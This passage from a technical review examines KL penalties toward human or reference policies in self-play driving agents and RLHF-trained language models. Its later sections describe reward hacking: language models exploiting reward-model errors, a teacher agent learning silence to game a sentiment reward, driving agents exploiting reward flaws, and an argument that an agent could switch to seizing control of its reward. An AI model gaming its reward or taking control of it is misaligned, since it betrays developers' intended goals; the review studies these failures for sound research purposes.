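where L is the ordinary PPO loss and λ is 0.06.

The human proxy was replayed traffic, in which the agent controlled one randomly chosen vehicle and all the others followed their recorded paths. The table gives results for 10,000 scenes not used in training. The last column is for scenes in which copies of the agent controlled every vehicle.

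| Agent | Collisions, replayed traffic | Off-road, replayed traffic | Goal reached, replayed traffic | Collisions with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.40% | 19.05% | 43.95% | 14.11% |
| Self-play | 27.30% | 7.00% | 67.40% | 8.94% |
| Self-play with penalty | 14.65% | 9.25% | 76.30% | 6.40% |
| Trained against replays | 19.50% | 10.25% | 71.70% | 13.20% |
| Trained against replays with penalty | 11.35% | 11.90% | 72.65% | 10.32% |

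The penalty nearly halved collisions with replayed traffic. Its effect was much smaller when agents drove with copies of themselves, and that smaller effect may be due to chance, because the main results come from one training run per method. When the researchers repeated training ten times on 50 scenes, the penalised agents collided slightly more than the others (5.0 per cent against 3.3). These figures also appear to be for agents driving with copies. The benefit therefore seems to lie in compatibility with other drivers, which is what a human anchor should provide.

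In the training scenes, 73 per cent of vehicles reach their destination without crossing another vehicle's path, so they never have to coordinate with anyone. On routes that cross at least one other path, agents without the penalty collided 40 to 65 per cent of the time in replayed traffic. The penalised agents' collision rate in replayed traffic was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than when they drove with copies of themselves, however many paths they crossed. Based on videos of 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute this to the penalised agents driving more like the recorded drivers and keeping larger distances from other vehicles.

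The rise in off-road events probably comes from flaws in the anchor. The recordings contain positions, so the researchers had to work out which acceleration and steering would have produced them and round each pair to one of 651 combinations. When they replayed these actions in the simulator, the Waymo cars left the road in 9.2 per cent of cases. A clone of these actions learns some of the same errors. The agents learned to avoid many of them, but off-road events became more common as λ increased.

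On unseen scenes, the clone collided about as rarely as the penalised agent, but it left the road in 19 per cent of cases and reached its goal much less often. Its low collision rate is a poor sign of driving ability, because a vehicle that has left the road can no longer hit anything.

Agents trained with the penalty directly against replayed traffic had the fewest collisions, though the paper correctly emphasises that self-play agents reached more goals. An agent that trains against replays can learn that other vehicles never give way, which is useful in this test but not true of human drivers.

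### A large traffic model as the anchor

A model cloned from 30 minutes of driving is a crude model of people. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with CAT-K, a model trained on about 500,000 scenes. CAT-K is a refined version of a traffic simulator called SMART, which works much like a language model. It uses the map and everything that has happened so far to predict each vehicle's next movement from a fixed vocabulary of 200 short movements.

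Five times a second, the SPACeR agent chooses from the same 200 movements as the anchor, so the researchers can calculate the KL divergence exactly by adding up 200 terms. The anchor receives the whole scene and its history, while the agent receives only its current surroundings within 50 metres. Training uses the anchor's probabilities but doesn't generate traffic with it, which would be slow. The finished agent runs without the anchor. It has about 65,000 parameters and simulates 212 scenes a second, compared with 3.2 million parameters and 22.5 scenes a second for CAT-K.

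Chang and colleagues measured realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The test runs a scene 32 times and uses the runs to estimate how likely the agent is to produce each value of a feature, such as speed or distance from the nearest vehicle. It then looks up the values from the recorded human trajectory. The score for a feature is

exp( (1/N) · Σ log p(recorded value) )

where the sum runs over the N time steps. The overall score combines the features and is higher when the recorded behaviour would have been a likely outcome for the agent. The distances in the table are between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 runs.

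| Agent | Vehicle realism | Distance from recorded path | Pedestrian and cyclist realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 0.648 |
| HR-PPO, as reproduced | 0.716 | 12.3 m | 0.668 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 0.729 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m | – |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 m | – |

SPACeR was clearly more realistic than the other self-play agents, but less realistic than its anchor. The researchers also report that it collided and left the road less often than either imitation model.

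SPACeR uses reverse KL, and the first version of the paper also used it in its reproduction of HR-PPO. The later version switched the reproduction to forward KL, as in the original HR-PPO, and reports whichever variant performed better. The change did not affect the main conclusions.

SPACeR's most informative experiments removed parts of the objective. The method can use the anchor as a KL penalty and as a separate reward of log τ(a) for each action. With only the ordinary driving rewards, realism was 0.70. Adding the log τ(a) reward to a goal-reaching reward gave 0.69, but adding the KL penalty raised realism to 0.73. A reward of log τ(a) alone favours the most common action, and the agents' behaviour became less varied during training. The KL penalty contains the same term but balances it with an entropy bonus, so the agent keeps some of the variety in human driving.

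When the researchers kept the KL penalty but removed the reward for reaching the goal, realism was 0.74. The penalty had made one of the few explicit rewards unnecessary, at least for producing realistic traffic. A goal reward may itself cause unnatural driving, because people do not drive as fast as they can to reach a point nine seconds away.

The reference model doesn't have to be very good. The SPACeR agent scored 0.732 for realism even though its reference model had only 300,000 parameters and scored 0.636. The agent can outperform this model because self-play lets it practise in situations that its own driving creates, and correct mistakes that the model would make there.

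### How much human data an anchor needs

SPACeR's anchor was trained on the full Waymo dataset, and in the main experiment pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths while the agents trained. Either could have made the agents more human-like. To remove this ambiguity, Cornelisse and colleagues let the agent control all road users in self-play and varied the amount of human data used for the anchor.

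The method, called spiced self-play, is close to HR-PPO, with a forward KL penalty and a λ of 0.075, but its simulator is far faster. Each agent trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. HR-PPO needed five days for 140 million steps. The agents started from random behaviour and earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

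The next table shows results for 10,000 unseen scenes in which the agent replaced the Waymo car and everyone else followed the recording. An agent counts as at fault in a collision if it was moving towards the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it. The imitation model is SMART with the CAT-K refinement.

| Agent | Human driving data | Arrived without incident | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
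|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation model | 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

A KL penalty based on thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation model trained on 2,500 times as much data. More data made little further difference to at-fault collisions. With only ten minutes of data, overall collisions rose and fewer agents arrived safely than with no penalty.

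The share of drives completed without incident barely changed, from 96.7 per cent without the penalty to 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes of data. Agents trained without human data were already competent among copies of themselves, colliding in 1.0 per cent of cases and leaving the road in 0.2 per cent. The penalty mainly changed how agents behaved around other vehicles. Collisions fell, but off-road events increased, as they had with HR-PPO.

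The at-fault figures may also make the penalised agents look safer than they are. They exclude collisions in which another vehicle hit the agent from behind or from the side. Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions shows that these rose from 0.6 per cent without the penalty to 1.3 per cent with 30 minutes of data. The penalised agents drove more slowly, and a replayed car doesn't brake for a slower vehicle ahead. All collisions fell from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent, a smaller drop than in at-fault collisions, and the published margins of error overlap.

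### Slower driving and less severe crashes

The average drive took 3.8 seconds without the penalty and 6.4 seconds with it. An agent has a reason to hurry even though its reward doesn't depend directly on speed, because each step of delay in training multiplies the value of the final reward by 0.99. Arriving after 38 steps instead of 64 therefore makes that reward worth about 30 per cent more. The penalty counteracts this by discouraging inhumanly fast driving. It reduced the agents' average error along the direction of travel from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, while the sideways error fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In the videos, penalised agents also leave more space behind the vehicle ahead and yield at junctions.

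To measure how serious the collisions were, Cornelisse and colleagues calculated the sudden change in the agent's speed on impact, which is a good predictor of injury:

Δv = 1.1 · (closing speed) · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the agent's mass and m₂ is the mass of whatever it hits. If two equally heavy cars collided while closing at 10 metres a second, each would change speed by 5.5 metres a second. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change in speed exceeds 15 miles an hour (6.7 metres a second). Without the penalty, 23.3 per cent of 213 at-fault collisions (about 50) exceeded that threshold, compared with 2.0 per cent of 62 (about one) with the penalty. The largest change in speed fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres a second.

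These results favour the penalty, but they need checking. The reported average collision speed for agents without the penalty is 2.10 metres a second, but the shares of their collisions above each speed threshold imply an average of at least 2.56.

Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. The imitation model scored highest, at 0.755, but had more at-fault collisions, so resembling recorded traffic more closely did not guarantee safer driving.

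The realism score has flaws too. Chang and colleagues describe a recorded driver who turned into a car park. Their agent drove straight on without touching the kerb, but received a low road-keeping score. The realism score also favours agents that collide in cases where sensor noise made the recorded car appear to hit something.

The two studies found different benefits from a simple clone. In the SPACeR experiments, HR-PPO raised realism by only 0.006, even though its clone was trained on the full dataset. The penalty weight was 0.01, because larger weights made training unstable, and training lasted one billion steps. Spiced self-play used a larger weight and 20 times as many steps, and raised realism by 0.045. The simulators and actions also differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the larger gain.

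### The data that the 30 minutes leave out

Cornelisse and colleagues trained the anchor on 30 minutes of driving. The agents also trained on road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. This metadata, as the researchers call it, is by their account cheaper to collect than driving demonstrations, but it is still essential. With the same 30-minute anchor, agents trained on 10 scenes had an at-fault collision rate of 14 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for agents trained on 50,000.

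The human drivers were also unusual. Waymo's data comes from experts who drive its test cars and may be more careful than most people. That would help if the aim is a considerate agent, but it would make the anchor a less suitable model of ordinary traffic.

The clones themselves were poor drivers. In replayed traffic, the 30-minute clone completed only 37 per cent of drives without incident, and the 30-hour clone 67 per cent. The penalised agents did far better because they were explicitly rewarded for arriving and not crashing. The penalty only had to make them favour human-like choices among the many that would succeed.

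The ten-minute clone may have been overconfident. It picked the exact recorded value for 23 per cent of action components, but its loss on unseen data was 15.7, compared with 5.3 for the 30-minute clone and 1.3 for the 30-hour one. A loss that high suggests it gave extremely low probabilities to many of the actions people took. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not know how properties of the anchor, such as its entropy, affect the result.

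### Natural driving without human data

GIGAFLOW is the strongest evidence that self-play can produce good drivers without human driving data. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained it on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Training took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. A single policy beat the best specialised systems on three established driving benchmarks, and it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in the researchers' own simulations.

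Its designers built driving norms into the reward. Besides reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, agents earned reward for staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, and lost reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating too sharply. The map shows each lane's direction, so lane alignment also determines which side of the road to use. The training maps included mirror images, and one benchmark has both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

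The training also varied the reward weights across agents. Some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each agent was given its own weights but not those of the others, so it had to cope with many kinds of driver. Fictitious co-play uses a similar idea.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and regard this as labour-intensive and brittle. Both descriptions are partly fair. Norms set out in traffic law, such as stopping at red lights, are fairly easy to write as rewards. A human anchor is most useful for norms that are harder to specify, such as how large a gap a driver should leave before pulling out, or when a driver with priority should give way anyway.

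A later attempt shows that the approach is not easy to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes agents trained with similar methods, without human driving data, for eventual use in the Estonian city of Tartu. In scenarios built to test these skills, the agents nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions. But they fell short of GIGAFLOW on two benchmarks. They also ignored stop signs, exploited flaws in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The stop-sign problem calls for a better reward, but reliance on cooperation is a typical result of training agents with copies of themselves.

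No study has compared GIGAFLOW and spiced self-play on the same test, so there is no direct evidence about which produces drivers that fit in better with people. The two methods could also be combined. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained agents that drive from camera images and deliberately used no human trajectories. The agents performed very well on benchmarks, but the paper predicts that the best real-world systems will also use human data, and suggests a KL penalty during self-play as one way to do this.

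### Taking an anchor to a new city

An anchor trained in one city may be useful in another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a behaviour-cloning policy on recorded driving in Boston and adapted it to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. Their method, NOMAD, uses the new city's map, speed limits and traffic density. A simple program places vehicles on the map and gives them destinations. The agents then practise by self-play, with a forward KL penalty toward the Boston policy.

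The unadapted clone reached its destination in 42 per cent of Singapore scenes. After self-play, the success rate was over 90 per cent, and realism rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. The increase in realism is more surprising, because the researchers measured it against Singapore drivers whose trajectories were not used in training.

The clone's choices depend on the lanes it observes, so a Boston anchor doesn't force the agent onto the wrong side of the road. If the clone has learned to follow a lane in the marked direction, much of that habit carries over. Wang and colleagues suggest that good driving differs between cities largely because the maps differ. That is plausible for turns and lane changes, but a map contains little about local customs, such as how readily drivers let others merge. Neither the simple reward nor a Boston anchor would teach the agent these customs.

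The training produces a series of policies that balance success and realism differently, and a designer can choose among them. But measuring realism requires recordings of local drivers. Without data from the new city, a designer could train the policies but would have to guess which was the most realistic.

### Traffic that doesn't react

The main weakness of the evidence for human-compatible driving is that none of these studies tested its agents with live drivers. Most of the results come from replayed traffic. If an agent pulls out too soon, a person might brake and avoid the crash, but a replayed car will hit it. If the agent passes through a gap with a few centimetres to spare, that counts as a success, although it might alarm a real driver.

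This could exaggerate the benefit of the penalty. Drivers would probably make room for an aggressive car, much as people worked around the self-play agents in Overcooked. Agents trained without the penalty might have fewer collisions on real roads than in the tests, while making other drivers brake.

A low collision rate in replayed scenes can overstate how well an agent coordinates with other drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly against replays, and these had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replayed scenes, fewer than any of the spiced agents. They had learned to drive among vehicles that did not react to them, and when they drove among copies of themselves the rate was 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

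The researchers also tested agents among vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes each vehicle react in a simple way, by keeping a safe distance from the one ahead. They used the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed other paths most often and ran each scene ten times.

| Agent | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, reactive traffic | Arrived without incident, reactive traffic |
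|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.9% | 3.8% | 89.3% |
| Spiced, 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% | 88.3% |
| Spiced, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
| Spiced, 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 89.0% |
| Spiced, 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 90.8% |
| Imitation model | 2.7% | – | – |

The collision rates have margins of 0.3 to 0.5 points. With replayed traffic, a 30-minute anchor nearly halved at-fault collisions, but with reactive traffic it reduced them by only about a quarter, and the three-hour anchor made almost no difference. The agents with the 30-hour anchor did best in both settings. Overall success with reactive traffic hardly changed. The penalised agents also no longer had clearly fewer at-fault collisions than the imitation model, although they still completed far more drives.

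These results are a reason to doubt the size of the benefit, but they don't settle it, because traffic controlled by a formula for keeping a safe distance isn't human traffic either. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 of GIGAFLOW's collisions on a benchmark that uses a version of the same formula. They blamed over half on the other vehicles, some of which swerved straight into the agent, and judged only five to be avoidable and GIGAFLOW's fault. The other vehicles followed people's recorded paths at speeds set by the formula, although the paper describes the test as driving among human drivers.

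The collision rates are also hard to translate into safety on the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and, counting crashes of any kind, one per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. A nine-second scene typically covers less than 100 metres, so an at-fault rate of 0.7 per cent would mean at least one collision every 14 kilometres. Some of those collisions happen only because replayed cars don't react, so the rates are better for comparing agents than for estimating how safe any of them would be.

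Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest testing agents with partners from separate training runs, or with people driving in virtual reality. Virtual reality would allow a direct test without putting anyone in danger. People could drive among agents trained with and without the penalty, not knowing which were which. Researchers could record how often these drivers crashed or had to brake or swerve.

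## Language models and the limits of staying close to a human-like model

The most widely used relative of these penalties is used to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model serves as the anchor policy τ and is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. Each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the penalty adds up over all the tokens in an answer.

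In language models, the KL penalty is mainly meant to keep the model close to the reference, where the reward model's scores are still reliable, rather than to aid exploration or coordination. A reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores can be badly wrong for answers unlike them.

### From melodies to chatbots

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied a KL penalty to networks that compose melodies. A network trained to predict the next note produced tunes that wandered without a theme. Rewarding it for following rules of music theory added structure, but no set of rules captures everything that makes a melody pleasing, so the penalty kept the network close to the original, which had learned from real melodies. Earlier researchers had often used recorded data only to get reinforcement learning started, which then overwrote what the network had learned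 from the data. Jaques and colleagues considered this a problem when the reward is incomplete or imperfect.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written rules with a learned reward model. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. People picked the best of four texts, and the reward for a text y was

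r(y) − λ · log( π(y) / τ(y) )

where r is the reward model's score. Averaged over the model's own texts, the second term is λ times the reverse KL.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage variety and to stop the model from moving too far from the texts for which r is valid. In the story task, people judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, much as a human anchor fills gaps in a driving reward. Runs with the same λ could end at different distances from the reference, so in some experiments they chose a target distance and adjusted λ by up to 2 per cent at a time to reach it.

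They also tried updating the reward model with fresh comparisons as the language model changed. People preferred the resulting language model's summaries of online posts 71 per cent of the time over those from a model trained with only the original comparisons. The updates made little difference on the story tasks. Fresh data extends the range in which the reward model is reliable, while a penalty keeps the language model within the existing range.

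### How human the reference model is

A language model trained to predict human text is a behavioural clone of the people who wrote it. Ziegler and colleagues' reference model came close to this because it was trained on web pages and then on books, but it imitated a mixture of many writers, and the researchers had adjusted it to favour likely words more than people do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) started from models that had also been trained on answers people wrote for that purpose.

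Current reference models are further from any human policy. In *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the usual reference as a model tuned to follow instructions, and sometimes one that has already been through reinforcement learning. Developers also commonly train models on text written by other models. A penalty toward such a reference preserves chatbot habits as well as human ones.

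This matters less for RLHF than it would for Diplomacy or Hanabi. The reward model has to be reliable for the kind of answers the reference gives, and developers can achieve this by collecting comparisons of the reference's own answers, whether or not a person would write such answers. But this means the success of RLHF is not evidence that the penalty produces human-like behaviour.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

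In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that without the KL penalty, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should be able to produce a variety of texts and express uncertainty.

The best policy under a reverse KL penalty, here called π*, is again the anchor's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/λ) and rescaled, and Bayes' rule has the same form. The reference is the prior, meaning the beliefs held before seeing the evidence, and exp(r/λ) measures how strongly the evidence favours each answer. Substituting π* into the training objective gives

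expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ τ) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

Since log Z does not depend on π, maximising the penalised reward is the same as bringing π as close as possible to the updated distribution π*.

Suppose the reference model answers a question politely 10 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores polite answers 1 and rude ones 0. At λ = 0.5, the reward counts as evidence that multiplies the odds of a polite answer by 7.4, which raises the share of polite answers to 45 per cent. At λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and nearly every answer is polite.

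*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. Many policies would always answer correctly, and they would all earn the same reward. As λ approaches zero, the penalised solution approaches one of these policies, the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning kept both groups in use at every positive λ they tried.

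The Bayesian reading explains why penalised models remain fluent and varied, but it takes the reward as given. If a reward model scores flattery as quality, training updates the language model on false evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want and that their account offers little guidance on choosing λ.

### Measuring over-optimisation

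Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a language model is trained too far on an imperfect reward. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained language models to score highly with a proxy and checked the answers with the gold model.

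The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

d · ( a − b · log d )

where a and b depend on the proxy and its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

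These curves support limiting how far the model moves, but they don't show that a penalty is the best way to do it. When Gao and colleagues varied λ, the gold score at any distance from the starting policy was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty raised only the proxy's score, so it was no better than stopping training early, and they left it out of their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limited the size of each update, which may have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

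A more recent study asks how far a model can safely move, given the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A small K leaves too little freedom to choose better answers. A small M leaves too little information about which answers are better, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers.

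The KL limit K should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence (a nat is the unit of KL under the natural logarithm). Designers who double the KL limit each time they double their data would soon be relying on scores that the data cannot support.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger ones. The researchers sampled answers from the reference and then chose among them or reweighted them, instead of training a language model by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than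 picking the best of several answers, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

### Why reasoning models often drop the penalty

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check, so there is often no learned reward model to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and removes the KL penalty. It argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so the penalty is unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025) takes the same approach for very long outputs.

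*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes two other reasons researchers have given for omitting the penalty: to let the model explore more and to save memory. A language model that already solves some of its training problems needs less help with exploration than the StarCraft and Minecraft agents did, and the penalty may keep it from trying unfamiliar methods.

Other recipes keep a very small KL penalty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a weight of 0.001 for problems with checkable answers. If the reward for a right answer is 1 higher than for a wrong one, the best policy at that weight is almost always right, however rare right answers were at the start. The penalty then mainly affects which right answers the policy gives.

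In a lecture on more recent practice, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that the penalty is also disappearing from the training of agents that use software tools. The developers of the GLM-5 model removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes have no reference model. Lambert and colleagues found that, for an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero.

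These recipes still limit change in other ways. In long tasks, the version of the model that generates attempts can differ slightly from the version trained on them, and the mismatch can make training unstable. Developers therefore ignore updates for tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions. Like a penalty toward the agent's previous policy, this doesn't limit how far the model eventually moves.

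A penalty can still be useful. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that it kept a reasoning model's outputs varied and made long training more stable than other techniques did. With a fixed reference, however, the penalty grew as the model improved and eventually dominated the objective. Periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model solved this. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, training with a fixed reference can stall after a few hundred steps.

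Replacing the reference can help with learned rewards too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared it with keeping the original reference and reducing λ in stages. The researchers chose the weights so that both methods would have the same best policy at every stage, yet replacing the reference worked better. They think this is because the penalty kept the model near the good answers it had just found. After several replacements, though, the reference is itself a product of reinforcement learning, so the benefit comes from steady progress rather than from staying close to human text.

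A penalty might also protect skills that the current rewards don't test, as it did in Minecraft. Lambert's chapter describes a 2026 study in which the loss of old skills closely tracked the KL divergence from the original model, with an R² of 0.96. But the same study found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. So a designer has reason to monitor the divergence, but may not need a penalty to keep it small.

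### Very high scores at little KL cost

A limit on KL divergence restricts how often a model can give unusual answers, but if one such answer earns an enormous score, the model can raise its average score substantially by giving it only rarely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can exploit this when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

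Suppose the measured reward is an answer's true value plus an error, and the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. This distribution has a heavy tail, and scores above t average 1.5t. Suppose also that a new policy differs from the reference only in scoring above some high threshold more often.

| Threshold t | Chance under reference | Chance under new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
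|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | about 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

As the threshold rises, the gain in average score stays the same while the KL divergence falls toward zero. With a high enough threshold, a policy could reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the scores instead had a light tail, with probability e^−t of exceeding t, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least about 12 nats.

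Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has a light tail, a policy very close to the reference must have almost the same average true value as the reference. The huge scores therefore come from the errors. This holds even if the reference copies people perfectly and the errors are not independent of the true value.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. The researchers tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for unusually high-scoring text. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. They could search only a tiny part of all possible text, so they could have missed a heavier tail.

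The prospects are much better when the errors have a light tail and are independent of the true value. If the true value also has a light tail and no upper limit, it grows without limit as the penalty weight falls to zero. Yet Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because text that fools a reward model often has features that people dislike.

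The simplest remedy is to limit the reward. If scores range from −1 to 1, an answer given once in 100,000 attempts can add at most 0.00002 to the average. The right-or-wrong rewards in reasoning training are already limited in this way, though a model can still raise its average by exploiting a faulty checker often. Capping the reward is less suitable when extreme outcomes matter. A trading agent with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

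Changing the form of the constraint may not help. Kwa and colleagues also studied a policy with no KL penalty that picks at random among the reference model's answers that score above a threshold. If errors in the score are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, raising the threshold eventually yields answers no better than average.

### What an uncertain imitator permits

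*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a different weakness in the reference itself. Keeping an agent close to a good imitator of a person doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the person. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent. The imitator can still be very accurate, with KL(person ‖ imitator) of only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly takes the action 1 per cent of the time, so its divergence is zero from the imitator but infinite from the person.

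An imitator should be unsure what a person would do in a situation it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the person's behaviour and gives models with shorter programs a higher prior probability. They argue that, for any simple event that has not yet happened, every program that fits the data has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues reward. Both fit the existing data equally well, so the imitator must keep giving some probability to the variant.

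If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer program has about one billionth of the shorter one's probability. An agent that waits for the event and then follows the reward-seeking program incurs a KL cost of at most about 30 × log 2, or 21 nats. This is the total for the rest of its life, because once the switch has happened the imitator expects the new behaviour to continue. (The published theorem divides by log 2 where the proof seems to require multiplication, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

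More data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly as data accumulates. The theorem doesn't imply that every such agent will misbehave, but it matters for safety if nearly maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward, and the agent is capable enough to discover this. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, so the theorem's relevance to real language models has to be tested empirically.

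To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. The researchers limited the total KL divergence for each conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

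With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Silence was unlikely under the reference model at first, so the agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, and staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching to this agent's in 85 per cent of comparisons.

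An agent that always does something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a student with repeated silence even that often. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, which is a reason to limit the total divergence instead of the average per token. Twenty nats over 256 tokens was enough to change the whole conversation, although the average of less than 0.1 nats per token seems strict.

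The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out, but it doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. It also suggests that anchors are hard to design. The overconfident robot clones made the penalty too strong in unfamiliar situations, while Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator makes it too weak because it is properly uncertain there.

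Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance could make matters worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved from one set of actions to another. Moving 1 per cent of the probability to a new action produces a distance of 0.01, whether people take that action often or never. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on this distance increases the probability only of actions that maximise the measured reward, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A limit on reverse KL at least rules out actions to which the anchor gives zero probability.

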